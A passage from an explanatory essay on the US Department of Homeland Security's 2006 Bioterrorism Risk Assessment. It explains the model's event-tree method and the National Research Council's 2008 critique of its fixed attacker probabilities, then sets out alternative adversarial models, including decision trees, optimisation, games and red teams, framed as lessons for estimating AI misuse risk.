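# The National Research Council's 2008 critique of the US bioterrorism risk assessment, and what it implies for estimating AI misuse risk

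## How did the 2006 assessment calculate the risk of a bioterrorist attack?

The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA) is a computer model that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to rank biological agents by the risk that terrorists will use them to kill people in the United States. DHS finished the first version in January 2006. It took the method from nuclear engineering, where analysts estimate the chance of a reactor accident by multiplying the chances of the failures that lead up to it. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council (NRC), the body through which the US National Academies advise the government, recommended that nobody base decisions on the result until DHS had corrected its faults, chiefly because terrorists, unlike reactor parts, make choices. DHS and several risk analysts disputed this. Anyone estimating the risk that somebody will use an AI system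 to cause a catastrophe now faces the same problem, since that risk depends in large part on what the person chooses to do.

### Why DHS built the model

US spending on defence against biological attack rose quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001. The White House, in *President Bush Signs Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), counted more than $10 billion since that year, and put funding for medical research on biodefence at 30 times its 2001 level. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 appeared the same day. Its unclassified text, the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), assigns DHS to conduct "routine capabilities assessments" to set priorities among investments, and a periodic senior-level review to find gaps in the defences and rebalance the spending.

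DHS gave the modelling to Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Columbus, Ohio. DHS had so little time that it set up no working groups with other departments, according to *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In the same report, health department officials said that DHS asked for their comments only once a draft existed.

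DHS completed the assessment on 31 January 2006 and issued the classified report on 1 October. The same year, it asked the National Research Council (NRC) to review the method. The committee, thirteen people under Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy, first met on 28 and 29 August, according to the NRC's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007). Most public information about the model comes from the committee's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), and from briefing slides that DHS attached to its reply.

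### Probabilistic risk assessment and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for analyzing events that are too rare to judge from past cases. The analyst lists the ways things could go wrong, gives each a probability and a consequence, and combines them into an estimate of risk. The method is founded on the Rasmussen Report, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor safety. The National Research Council's chapter on the model, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, notes that DHS cited two of the commission's later documents as the basis for the BTRA.

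Richard Denning of Battelle explained to the committee at its first meeting how the method for reactor accidents was transferred to biological terrorism. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Denning called the move "in general straightforward". Each scenario *s* in the slides has a probability *p* and a consequence *C*, and the analyst adds up the risk over all these triplets. The new model kept the reactor method's event tree but not its fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

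An event tree is a diagram that starts from a single point and splits at each step into branches, one for each thing that could happen next. The probabilities of the branches at each split add up to 1. Each route from the starting point to the tip of a branch is one scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the route, each of which may depend on what came before.

In an example with invented numbers, a tree has two steps. First, an attacker picks plan A with probability 0.8 or plan B with probability 0.2. The police then stop plan A three times in four, and plan B half the time. If the police don't stop the attack, plan A kills 100 people and plan B kills 2,000.

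| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A goes ahead | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| Police stop plan A | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B goes ahead | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Police stop plan B | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 220, the expected number of deaths per attempt. If attackers make one attempt every ten years, that comes to 22 deaths a year. Plan B accounts for 200 of the 220, or 91% of the risk, even though attackers rarely pick it.

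The attacker's 0.2 and the police's 0.5 enter the multiplication in exactly the same way, although one is a guess about what somebody wants and the other measures how good the police are. (In a decision tree, the main alternative, the first split would belong to someone pursuing a goal.)

### Seventeen stages

The BTRA tree had 17 stages, in roughly the order in which an attack would unfold. The first stage covered four kinds of attacker (international organisations, state-sponsored organisations, domestic organisations, and individuals or small groups) and set how often each begins an attempt. The second stage split eight ways by type of target and the third split 28 ways by agent, which makes 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 paths after three stages. The National Research Council calculated that all 17 stages together allowed a maximum of just over a billion paths.

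Twelve of the stages were the attacker's choices. They covered how often to try, which target, which agent, eight further decisions about how to obtain, prepare, move and use the agent, and whether to strike again. Four were interdiction stages, spread from acquisition to the attack itself, at which the authorities either stopped the plot or didn't. The first of these also covered technical failure by the attackers. The last stage represented the defenders' response, which depended on whether a person noticed the attack, a monitoring system detected it, or neither.

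The model treated all 17 steps as random draws from assigned probabilities, regardless of who was supposed to be making the decision. These draws determined which target a terrorist chose, whether a police raid succeeded, and whether an attack was detected.

The draws partly depended on each other. The probability of a given target varied with the kind of group, for instance, and the probability of a given agent varied with the target. Battelle's analysts knew that real attackers might choose the agent first, but for the 2006 version they put the target first. They removed combinations that they thought inconceivable and kept the merely poor choices, with a high probability of failure. Within the tree, each stage could depend only on earlier stages.

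### Where the probabilities came from

Such a tree needs thousands of probabilities, and historical data were too scarce to provide them. DHS got most of them through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probability estimates.

Accounts differ on who the specialists were. In its technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) wrote that it had elicited probabilities from intelligence analysts, who took terrorists' objectives and ways of deciding into account. The committee, going by the model's documentation, understood that most of the experts worked at Battelle. The slides suggest a mixture that varied by stage. For the frequency of attempts, Battelle combined international historical data with intelligence. For targets it compared the options in pairs. For the choice of agent, intelligence analysts gave a coarse ranking, mostly by how familiar each agent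 was to terrorists, and Battelle made a second, more detailed assessment from the agents' characteristics. It then combined the two:

selection probability = (analysts' figure)^0.6 × (characteristics figure)^0.4

With invented inputs of 0.2 from the analysts and 0.05 from Battelle, this gives about 0.115, while equal weights would give 0.1. The 28 results would still need rescaling to add up to 1. The model therefore treated a choice as a chance event whose probability combined two judgments, using exponents that someone had also set by judgment.

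Battelle also wanted to know how sure the experts were. It first planned to ask them how likely option one was, then how likely option two was if option one was ruled out, and so on. For each question, they would give a lower and an upper figure, which Battelle would treat as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Experts found it hard to think this way, so they gave probabilities for the whole set of options and Battelle converted them. For example, if an expert gave four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer to the first question would be 0.4. The second would be 0.3 divided by the remaining 0.6, or 0.5, and the third would be 0.2 divided by the remaining 0.3, or two thirds. Battelle then put a beta distribution around each of these figures, which is a curve over the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be narrow for a confident expert and wide for an unsure one.

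### Five hundred trees for each agent

Each branch therefore had a range of possible probabilities instead of the single number used in the toy example. Risk analysts distinguish this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right probability, from aleatory uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if one knew it.

The full tree was too big to solve in one go, so Battelle took the agents one at a time. For each agent the calculation went like this:

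1. Set the probability of choosing that agent to 1 and of choosing any other to 0.
2. Draw one value from each of the distributions, of which there were more than 3,000. The result is a complete tree with ordinary fixed probabilities, like the one in the toy example.
3. Multiply along every path, and attach to each path that ends in a completed attack a distribution of possible deaths.
4. Weight those distributions by the probabilities of their paths and add them together. This gives one overall distribution of deaths for the tree, with a mean, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile.
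5. Go back to step 2, until there are 500 trees.

Battelle then merged the results for the 28 agents, using the probability that an attacker would select each one. It made the draws in step 2 with Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice. The 500 draws therefore cover the range more evenly than purely random draws would.

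A separate set of models, only loosely connected to the tree, produced the distributions of deaths. Battelle simulated 1,000 outcomes for each distribution. Only 11 of the 17 stages affected the number of deaths, but Battelle could still need nearly 140,000 distributions for a single agent.

A single agent's tree could in theory have more than 35 million paths, but most stopped early because the authorities intervened or the attackers failed. The 2006 report counted 1,184 scenarios for one agent and 192,928 for the agent with the largest tree. (Battelle's slides show 870,000 surviving paths for one agent, so the two counts presumably follow different rules.) Given that the attacker had chosen the agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. At that probability, a scenario that killed 30,000 people would add three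 millionths of a death to the agent's estimated risk. That risk was the sum of a great many contributions of about that size, none of which anyone could check against experience.

### The ranking and its users

The assessment's main product was a chart that showed each of the 28 agents as a vertical line on a logarithmic scale, with a dot for the mean expected deaths and ticks for the 5th and 95th percentiles. The model also estimated illnesses and direct economic costs, but the chart ranked the agents by deaths.

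The scale had no units because DHS normalised the results, dividing every figure by the total mean risk of all 28 agents so that their means added up to 1. In the toy example, plan A would appear as 0.09 and plan B as 0.91 whether the total was 220 deaths or 220,000. The committee later objected to this normalisation. As a cross-check, DHS also ran a much simpler analysis in parallel, scoring the agents on several criteria, and reported that it confirmed 75% to 80% of the main model's prioritisation. That is some evidence that the order did not depend on the details of the event tree, but weaker evidence that the order was right, since DHS produced both analyses.

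DHS ranked agents because the government offices it served had said they expected groups of agents in order of risk. The best-documented of these offices is the White House Homeland Security Council, whose representative, James Petro, told the committee in August 2006 that relative priorities were useful to the council's staff. The ranking was meant to expose gaps in the country's defences and to inform the balance of spending among them. DHS added "tailored" assessments for narrower questions, such as which agents to prioritise in research or in developing medical countermeasures. It also listed three areas where better knowledge would most reduce the uncertainty. One was intelligence on terrorist organisations' preferences, which are the inputs to most of the tree.

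It is harder to establish how much the results changed anything. In another chapter, *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, the National Research Council committee wrote that it did not know how the various agencies would use them. By the time GAO audited their use a few years later, DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk assessments covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, including new editions of the BTRA in 2008 and 2010. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found one clear use of the biological assessments, which was to check that BioWatch, DHS's network of air sensors in major cities, could generally detect the highest-ranked agents. Of 12 plans for responding to the four kinds of attack, two drew directly on the risk assessments. Officials said another seven had done so indirectly,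 but GAO could not confirm this because DHS had no documents showing it. The remaining three did not use the assessments, and for two of those, officials said they had not known the assessments existed.

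## What did the committee find wrong, and how did DHS answer?

The National Research Council committee objected mainly to having experts supply probabilities in advance for the twelve stages of the tree where the attacker makes a choice. Terrorists look at the defences and choose whatever they think will serve their aims, so the chance that they pick a given attack depends on what it would achieve and on what the defender has already done. The committee wanted analysts to work out attack probabilities from those two things, as an output of the analysis instead of an input.

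To illustrate the problem, it supposed that scientists find an agent to be far deadlier than anyone had thought. Analysts would update the model of deaths, and the estimated toll of an attack would rise, but the estimated chance that a terrorist chooses that agent would not change.

The committee accepted that experts could in principle supply sensible probabilities if they first thought through the whole decision from the attacker's point of view. It considered this very difficult because there were so many stages, and it saw no evidence that anyone had done it. Even good estimates would go out of date as soon as the United States changed its defences and terrorists noticed.

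### What fixed probabilities do to the value of a defence

In an invented example, attackers choose attack X with probability 0.8 and attack Y with probability 0.2. X causes a loss of 100 and Y a loss of 80, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96. The government can buy a defence that cuts the loss from X to 10, and another that does the same for Y.

| Defences bought | Expected loss, fixed probabilities | Loss if the attacker always picks the worse attack |
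|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 100 |
| Against X | 24 | 80 |
| Against Y | 82 | 100 |
| Against both | 10 | 10 |

The defence against X removes three quarters of the risk if the probabilities are fixed, but only a fifth if the attacker always picks the option that causes the greater loss, because the attacker then switches to Y.

By contrast, the fixed probabilities undervalue the second defence once the first is in place. They value it at 14 whether or not the government has already dealt with X. Against the switching attacker, it is worth nothing on its own and 70 once the first defence is in place. An official relying on the fixed probabilities might well buy only the first defence, even though adding the second would provide most of the benefit.

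An attacker who always finds the worst option is an extreme case, and DHS objected to assuming one (see the next section). The committee wanted DHS to test the defences against attacks designed to get around them, and said it was not asking anyone to predict what terrorists would do. It accepted that this testing would give a cautious estimate of risk.

### "The analysts already thought of that"

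DHS replied that the intelligence analysts had already weighed the attackers' aims when they estimated the probabilities. According to DHS, its programme manager Steve Bennett made this point to the committee on 10 February 2007, and committee member Stephen Pollock then said that an analyst could account for an attacker's reasoning in a single probability. DHS complained that the final report left out Pollock's view. It also rejected the claim that the probabilities did not reflect consequences.

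Battelle's slides partly support DHS here. Battelle scored each agent's characteristics, including lethality, ease of acquisition and stability, and used that score in calculating the probability that the agent would be chosen. If a discovery doubled an agent's score, the formula would raise its selection figure by about a third (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32) before rescaling. But somebody would have to go back and change the score, because nothing in the model connected it to the estimate of deaths. So the committee was right about how the model would respond to a discovery, but a later chapter of its report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, went too far in calling the probabilities independent of the potential consequences.

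DHS's reply also depends on who the experts were, and the committee and DHS described them differently. According to a DHS briefing of February 2007, the intelligence inputs came from a panel of 12 senior analysts. This matters because an analyst who follows a terrorist group for a living usually has a better basis for judging what it wants than a contractor's scientist does.

DHS then looked for outside support. At its request, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell reviewed the literature and polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five of them (John Garrick, Ralph Keeney, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, Robin Keller and Henry Willis) agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for analysing terrorism. Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to add other methods. None of the seven wanted to abandon probabilistic analysis.

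That is decent evidence that the profession had not rejected PRA for terrorism, but it is much weaker evidence about the BTRA. In the letter DHS attached to its reply, von Winterfeldt and Ezell state that the experts did not necessarily know the BTRA and had answered about the methods in general. In their accompanying note, they also define PRA broadly enough to include decision trees, one of the committee's own alternatives. Von Winterfeldt also directed a DHS-supported university centre that was helping Battelle plan the 2008 edition of the BTRA.

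The note also contains a better argument than the poll. Von Winterfeldt and Ezell point out that every probability depends on what one currently knows, including the probability of a terrorist attack. Analysts can estimate the probabilities of attack given today's defences, then estimate them again when the defences change. Their example is equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, which they expected to deter terrorists from trying such missiles at all.

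In the X and Y example, experts who heard about the defence against X might revise the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. The expected loss would then be 1 + 72 = 73, much closer to the switching attacker's 80 than to the original 24. So expert probabilities can account for an adaptive adversary if someone asks the experts again for each defence under consideration. The BTRA was badly suited to this. The National Research Council committee noted in its 2007 interim report that officials could change the model's assumptions only through an analyst and after a significant delay.

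### Normalised results

The committee next criticised DHS for publishing each agent's risk only as a share of the total. It imagined a country that had cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third by installing biological detectors as small and cheap as smoke alarms and teaching people to shelter indoors when they went off. It pointed out that none of the BTRA's normalised results would change. It also complained that DHS had never disclosed the total it divided by, so nobody could recover the actual risks or check them by other means.

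DHS answered that the 2006 report explained the calculation, and that its customers in the White House and DHS had asked for relative risk. It added that removing the normalisation would be a "push of a button". DHS also produced emails in which Pollock helped a Battelle statistician improve the measure days after the first briefing.

The emails support DHS less strongly than it claimed. The 2006 method divided the result of each of the 500 random draws by the average total, so an agent's upper estimate could exceed 1, meaning more than the total risk. Pollock approved a plan to divide each result by the total from the same draw instead, which keeps every share below 1. But he added that whether DHS should be looking at relative contributions at all was "another issue".

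DHS's customers may well have wanted only an order of priority, and shares are enough for that. Nobody can use shares alone to work out how much to spend on biodefence overall, or what a defence that works against every agent is worth. Still, DHS had the unnormalised figures and could have released them to the officials who used the ranking, so this was more a reason to change the chart than to distrust the model.

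### Repeated attacks and other alleged errors

The BTRA allowed an attacker who had succeeded once to strike again, and it needed the expected number of successful attacks before the authorities stopped the series. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, that number is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.9 this gives 10. The formula in the 2006 report was 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², which gives 1.25. It also gives 1.25 when λ = 1, although the attacks would then never end. The committee pointed out the error on a visit to Battelle in October 2006. Battelle's later briefing material used 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91 for λ = 0.9.

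DHS said that the first formula was a misprint and that its calculations used the second, which it agreed was also wrong. But the average value of λ in the model was 0.64 for attackers who produced the agent in the United States and 0.56 for those who produced it abroad. At those values, the formula overstated the number of attacks by factors of 2.14 and 1.71, not by ten. The committee's published graph has a note that the committee chose a λ of 0.9 only for illustration, but the version that DHS answered in May 2007 did not include that note.

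DHS also argued that the error did not affect the published results, because it inflated every agent's risk equally and normalisation cancelled it out. This is nearly right, but the cancellation may not have been exact. The error arose only for attackers who struck more than once, and its size depended on where they worked. Different types of attacker differed in both respects and favoured different agents. The remaining distortion between two agents could hardly have exceeded a factor of about two, and DHS did not expect it to have changed the ranking.

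The committee's more basic complaint about this stage was that a first attack would change nearly every probability in the tree. DHS had allowed for that, but the adjustment was very small for a country that has just suffered a biological attack. For later attacks, DHS multiplied the chance of getting past the authorities by 0.9 at each of three stages, which cuts the overall chance of success to about 0.7 of its original value.

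DHS and the National Research Council committee also disagreed about the 500 trees. The committee showed that this sampling was unnecessary for calculating the overall distribution of deaths. If an expert thinks a branch's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the distribution is the same as if the expert had said 0.2. Only the average affects the result, so DHS could collect single probabilities and skip the draws.

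DHS accepted the mathematics but rejected the advice, because the spread between the 500 trees showed officials how unsure the experts were. DHS had used that spread to decide which agents really differed in risk and which belonged in the same tier. Without it, officials might have taken a ranking of agents from 1 to 28 at face value. DHS added that solving the tree took only minutes, since most of the computing time went to estimating deaths. DHS has the better case here, at least for a product meant to sort agents into groups.

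DHS searched the draft for the mathematical errors that the committee had said were widespread. It found three possible errors and conceded only the one in the formula for repeated attacks. The other two concerned how Battelle drew its random samples, and DHS attributed them to misunderstandings. The National Research Council nevertheless kept the charge in its summary of the published report, which refers to mistakes "that have corrupted results". The error in the repeated-attack formula doesn't support that claim for the published ranking.

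### The disease model

DHS used an SEIR model to estimate how far an infection would spread. This type of model divides the population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people, and calculates how many move from one group to the next over time. The committee found DHS's version more complicated than the data could support. The National Academies chapter gives the example of a smallpox epidemic that starts with one infected person. The model followed every possible route of transmission, but the figures behind it were so uncertain that the committee called its precision illusory.

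DHS said that the committee had reviewed the wrong model and criticised a proposal for the 2008 edition, which Battelle presented on 9 February 2007. The 2006 edition had used SEIR modelling only for the 6 contagious agents out of 28. For the other 22 it had used a different model, which the committee's chapter on the subject did not discuss. DHS also complained that the committee had barely mentioned DHS's models of how agents spread through air, food and water, which took up much of the 1,800 pages of electronic appendices.

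DHS traced the mistake to an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who was not on the committee. Lipsitch had heard most of the February presentation and wrote that he'd had only an hour's exposure to the work. DHS set passages of the draft beside the email, and the wording is almost identical.

Lipsitch's email seriously criticized the model, in which he counted dozens of compartments and dozens of parameters. Some of the world's leading modellers had disagreed about smallpox after 2001 and took several years to find out why, even though smallpox had better data than nearly any other agent on the list. He proposed dropping the model and having specialists discuss each agent for a day, then give probabilities for three outcomes: the outbreak stays about as large as the number first infected, it grows well beyond that but remains small compared with the population, or it reaches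 at least a tenth of the population.

If DHS's account is correct, this criticism does little to weaken the 2006 results, especially for the 22 noncontagious agents. But it applies fully to the model DHS was planning to use for every agent in 2008.

### From "adequate but incomplete" to "should not be used"

The committee judged the same model very differently in its two reports. In the interim report, it called the method mostly "consistent with well-accepted practice" in fields such as reactor safety, and encouraged DHS to keep building on it. DHS quotes another passage of that report as calling the method "adequate but incomplete". A year and a half later, the committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the BTRA until DHS had corrected the faults, and that an independent panel of senior technical advisers oversee the work.

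The committee said in the draft that it had received the full 2006 report only after issuing its interim one. It had cautioned in the interim report that its conclusions were based entirely on two days of briefings and might change. DHS disputed the dates. Its records showed that it had sent copies of the full report to Parnell, committee member Gerald Brown and the Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006, about three months before the interim report came out.

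The copies can't explain much of the change, whoever is right about them, because the National Research Council committee had already made most of its diagnosis in 2007. Its interim report said that static probabilities might suit nuclear reactors but were insufficient for an intelligent adversary. It also called the calculation of normalised risk "flawed" and warned that the method hid the size of the risk. In its defence, DHS pointed out that the committee had already raised the problem of adversaries, and asked what it had learned since. The complaints about the formula for repeated attacks and the disease model were new, but DHS had its strongest answers to those. The committee seems to have changed its mind mainly about how much the old problem mattered.

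The final report has 13 recommendations, of which the verdict is the last. Several of the others deal with the faults described above. The committee also asked DHS to:

- define its technical terms and document the model well enough for scientific peer review
- drop the stages for the frequency of attacks and for repeated attacks, and merge others
- build a tool that officials could run quickly to test new assumptions and compare defences
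- cover newly recognised threats
- count economic, environmental and agricultural losses as well as deaths and illness.

DHS called the last of these a matter of scope, and said it had already added such losses to the 2008 edition.

DHS was responding to a draft it received in January 2008 for a security review, and the published text is milder in places. The draft said that the BTRA "does not consider" intelligent adversaries, while the published National Academies chapter says that it "does not properly model" them. DHS also quotes the draft as saying that the committee's proposed decision tree "resolves all of the major deficiencies", but the published chapter says only that it has the potential to do so. DHS took the committee to be rejecting PRA for terrorism altogether, because the draft called PRA, as used in the BTRA, "the wrong framework". The published chapter recommends that DHS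 explore other models "in addition to using event trees", which is close to what Bier and Haimes had told the pollsters.

The committee did not soften its verdict. DHS had described that verdict as advice to discard the analysis "in its entirety", but even in its draft, the committee had asked DHS only to stop using the results until it had corrected them.

DHS was more conciliatory in public, promising in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future editions. It had already told the committee in February 2007 that the 2008 edition would keep the event tree, because the budget, schedule and presidential directives did not allow another method.

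## What could replace fixed attack probabilities?

The National Research Council committee proposed three models that calculate the attacker's choice instead of relying on experts to estimate its probability: a decision tree, an optimisation and a game. Gregory Parnell, the committee's chair, outlined the tree. Committee member Gerald Brown developed the optimisation with two colleagues, and another member, David Banks, developed the game with one. According to the National Academies chapter on improving the BTRA, the committee thought that each model might be insufficient alone, but that some combination would work.

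### A tree in which the attacker decides

The decision tree keeps most of the BTRA's structure, but the analyst works backwards from the ends of the tree. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst selects the branch with the highest expected damage. Events outside the attacker's control, such as police raids and technical failures, keep their probabilities, which the analyst uses to average the expected damage across the branches.

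In the invented example from the start, plan A has a one-in-four chance of killing 100 people and plan B has an even chance of killing 2,000. Their expected tolls are 25 and 1,000, so the attacker picks plan B. The expected toll per attempt is then 1,000, compared with 220 under the experts' probabilities. If the police learn to stop plan B 99 times in 100, analysts can work out without going back to the experts that the attacker will switch to plan A, because plan B's expected toll falls to 20.

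The committee expected that DHS could build this model fairly quickly, using commercial software and much of the work already done for the 2008 edition. But the tree leaves out how often attackers try, so its results are damage per attack, not per year. They can show which attack would be worst and how much a defence would help, but not whether bioterrorism deserves more money than, say, influenza.

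### Choosing defences that the attacker will see

Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, went further and looked for the best defences to buy. Their defender-attacker-defender model has three moves. The government invests in defences, on a scale too large to hide. The attacker looks at them and picks the most damaging attack. The government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought, such as a stockpile of vaccine. If *d* is the defence, *a* the attack and *m* the response, the government is looking for the *d* that gives

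min over d { max over a [ damage(d, a) − max over m in M(d) of mitigation(d, a, m) ] }

where M(d) is the set of responses that defence *d* makes possible. For each defence, the analyst works out what every attack would cost after the best available response, and notes the worst result. The best defence is the one whose worst result is smallest.

Their numerical example has three attacks and three defensive options, which cost 2, 3 and 5. It allows only some combinations of options.

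| Defence | Cost | Damage from attacks 1, 2, 3 before any response | Worst damage after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 2 | 10, 5, 7 | 9 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 6, 8, 7 | 6.5 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Options 1 and 2 | 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 3.5 |
| Options 2 and 3 | 8 | 5, 5, 4 | 5 |

A government with a budget of 3 should buy option 2. This makes two responses possible: one reduces the damage from attack 2 by 2, and the other reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 by 1 each. If the government knew which attack it was facing, it could always get the damage down to 6, as in the formula above. In the full model, the government can't identify the attack exactly and has to divide its effort, which leaves damage of 6.5 from either attack. A government with a budget of 8 should buy options 1 and 2 and leave the rest unspent, because the most expensive package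 leaves more damage.

The model also produces attack probabilities. With option 2 in place, the attacker picks attacks 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each. This is the mix that hurts the government most, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

This model still uses experts, but Brown and colleagues wanted them to estimate what each side can do and what resources each activity uses up, rather than attack probabilities. The BTRA's experts had apparently already explained their judgments in these terms before converting them into a few classes such as "not likely" (0.2), "likely" (0.5) and "very likely" (0.8).

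The same reasoning applies to whether the government should keep its response to an attack secret. If a response cuts the damage from every attack by the same percentage, the worst attack stays the worst, and the government might as well advertise it in the hope of deterring people. If a response works far better against one attack than the others, hiding it may lead the attacker to choose the attack that the government can handle. Brown and colleagues offered the case for secrecy only as a conjecture.

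To reduce the BTRA's long tree to three moves, the analyst swaps neighbouring steps of attacker and defender. This is mathematically valid only if both sides can divide their effort in any proportion, but many real choices are all or nothing. After a swap, the government may also have to commit to a vaccine before the attacker has released anything, which makes the attack look worse than it would be. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the results might not be very accurate after many such swaps.

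### A game with uncertain costs

Both models so far use a single figure for the damage from each attack, although nobody knows these figures well. Banks and Anderson (2006), in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, used random draws instead. They considered three scenarios (no smallpox attack, a single attack, and attacks on several cities) and four defences that US officials had discussed in 2002. Each defence except mass vaccination adds further measures to the one before it. After short interviews with specialists, they estimated a range of costs for each of the 12 combinations of scenario and defence. They then drew 100 complete tables of costs at random and counted how often each defence came out best.

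| Rule for choosing, and chance of any attack if the US only stockpiles vaccine | Stockpile vaccine | Add disease surveillance | Also vaccinate key personnel | Vaccinate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst cost (no probabilities) | 9 | 24 | 26 | 41 |
| Minimise the expected cost, 5% | 96 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimise the expected cost, 30% | 15 | 29 | 40 | 16 |
| Minimise the expected cost, 2% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

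Vaccinating everyone comes out best most often under the worst-case rule, but hardly ever if an attack is unlikely. Banks and Anderson thought the worst-case version of their game was unrealistic because it assumes that neither side knows the other's plans, and Americans had been debating theirs in public. The alternative needs the probability of each attack under each defence. These probabilities change with the defence, as the committee wanted, but somebody still has to supply them, and which defence comes out best depends heavily on their values.

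The cost figures are also rough. Banks and Anderson valued a life at $750,000 in one place and $2.86 million in another, and they presented the exercise as an illustration. They warned that looking at smallpox alone could be completely misleading, since terrorists could use truck bombs or another disease instead.

### Red teams

The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to beat the defenders. The players have to immerse themselves in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs, and work with limited resources and information. DHS already ran large exercises, but in TOPOFF 3, the most comprehensive, the defenders practised responding to attacks scripted in advance.

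A red team can come up with an attack that no analyst put into the tree, and it is cheap compared with the defences it tests. The committee suggested using one to check the BTRA's favoured scenarios. But a red team cannot determine how to divide a budget. If it finds a way past the air sensors in a city, officials learn of a weakness but still don't know whether to spend their next $100 million on sensors, vaccines or hospitals.

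### Would terrorists know what does most harm?

DHS objected that the decision tree and the optimisation assume an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most damage. A biological attack involves many steps whose effects are often unintuitive. The US government had spent a decade on consequence models and still couldn't always predict the toll, so terrorists were unlikely to do better. DHS argued that the models should use the toll that terrorists expect, but that nobody had data on this. It added that terrorist groups have complex aims, which analysts can't easily turn into one quantity to maximise.

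The National Academies chapter has a partial answer. It cites a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence that the group did want to maximise damage, and notes that if terrorists want something else, the United States will suffer less than the model predicts. It accepts that the optimisation is very conservative, but defends this as "what good management does".

This works for estimating the size of the loss but not for deciding how to spend the money. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell, Steve Bennett, Detlof von Winterfeldt and two colleagues objected that planning for the worst can draw money away from likelier attacks. Suppose an exotic attack would kill 1,000 people and a familiar one 200, and terrorists would choose the familiar one 95% of the time because they know how to do it. The expected toll is 5% of 1,000 plus 95% of 200, or 240 deaths. The government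 can either halve the toll of the exotic attack or cut that of the familiar one to 20. A worst-case planner would guard against the exotic attack, which would lower the expected toll to 215, while guarding against the familiar one would lower it to 69.

Ezell and colleagues preferred to keep a formula that DHS used widely:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs × consequence of success

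Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Experts would estimate them for a stated baseline of defences and reassess them when the defences changed, much as von Winterfeldt and Ezell had suggested in their note for DHS. But ten possible defences allow 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of intelligence analysts to assess one by one. An optimisation can search them without questioning the panel about each one, once it has the damage figures.

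### Brown and Cox's reply

Both sides of this argument had a stake in it. Brown and his co-author Tony Cox had sat on the committee, and Bennett managed the BTRA. Von Winterfeldt had served on the BTRA's expert panel in 2005 and, with Ezell, had run the poll for DHS.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that a ranking of attacks can become wrong once terrorists learn it. If a terrorist sees the defender's ranking of five attacks, and avoids the top two as too well guarded and the bottom two as too hard, the middle one becomes the most likely. A ranking can also become right because terrorists follow it. A terrorist who doesn't know what will work may copy whatever the defender considers most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one. Neither effect occurs with earthquakes, which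 don't respond to predictions. This is a good reason to keep rankings secret, but the BTRA report was classified, so the argument applies mainly to what terrorists could infer from the defences they saw.

Their other example applies even if the ranking stays secret. An attacker has the resources for either attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an unguarded target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, cutting the toll there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, cutting the toll at either to 200,000.

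If the attacker can't learn anything more, B is the better choice. Guarding B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, and splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. Now suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which has a 30% chance of success. Guarding B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence now saves 576,000, made up of 480,000 from the cases where B works and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 from the cases where it doesn't.

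In a third case, the attacker can test both plans, and picks A if both would work.

| What the attacker can find out | Probability of attack A, attack B | Expected lives saved by guarding B | Expected lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0, 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4, 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 0.3, 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

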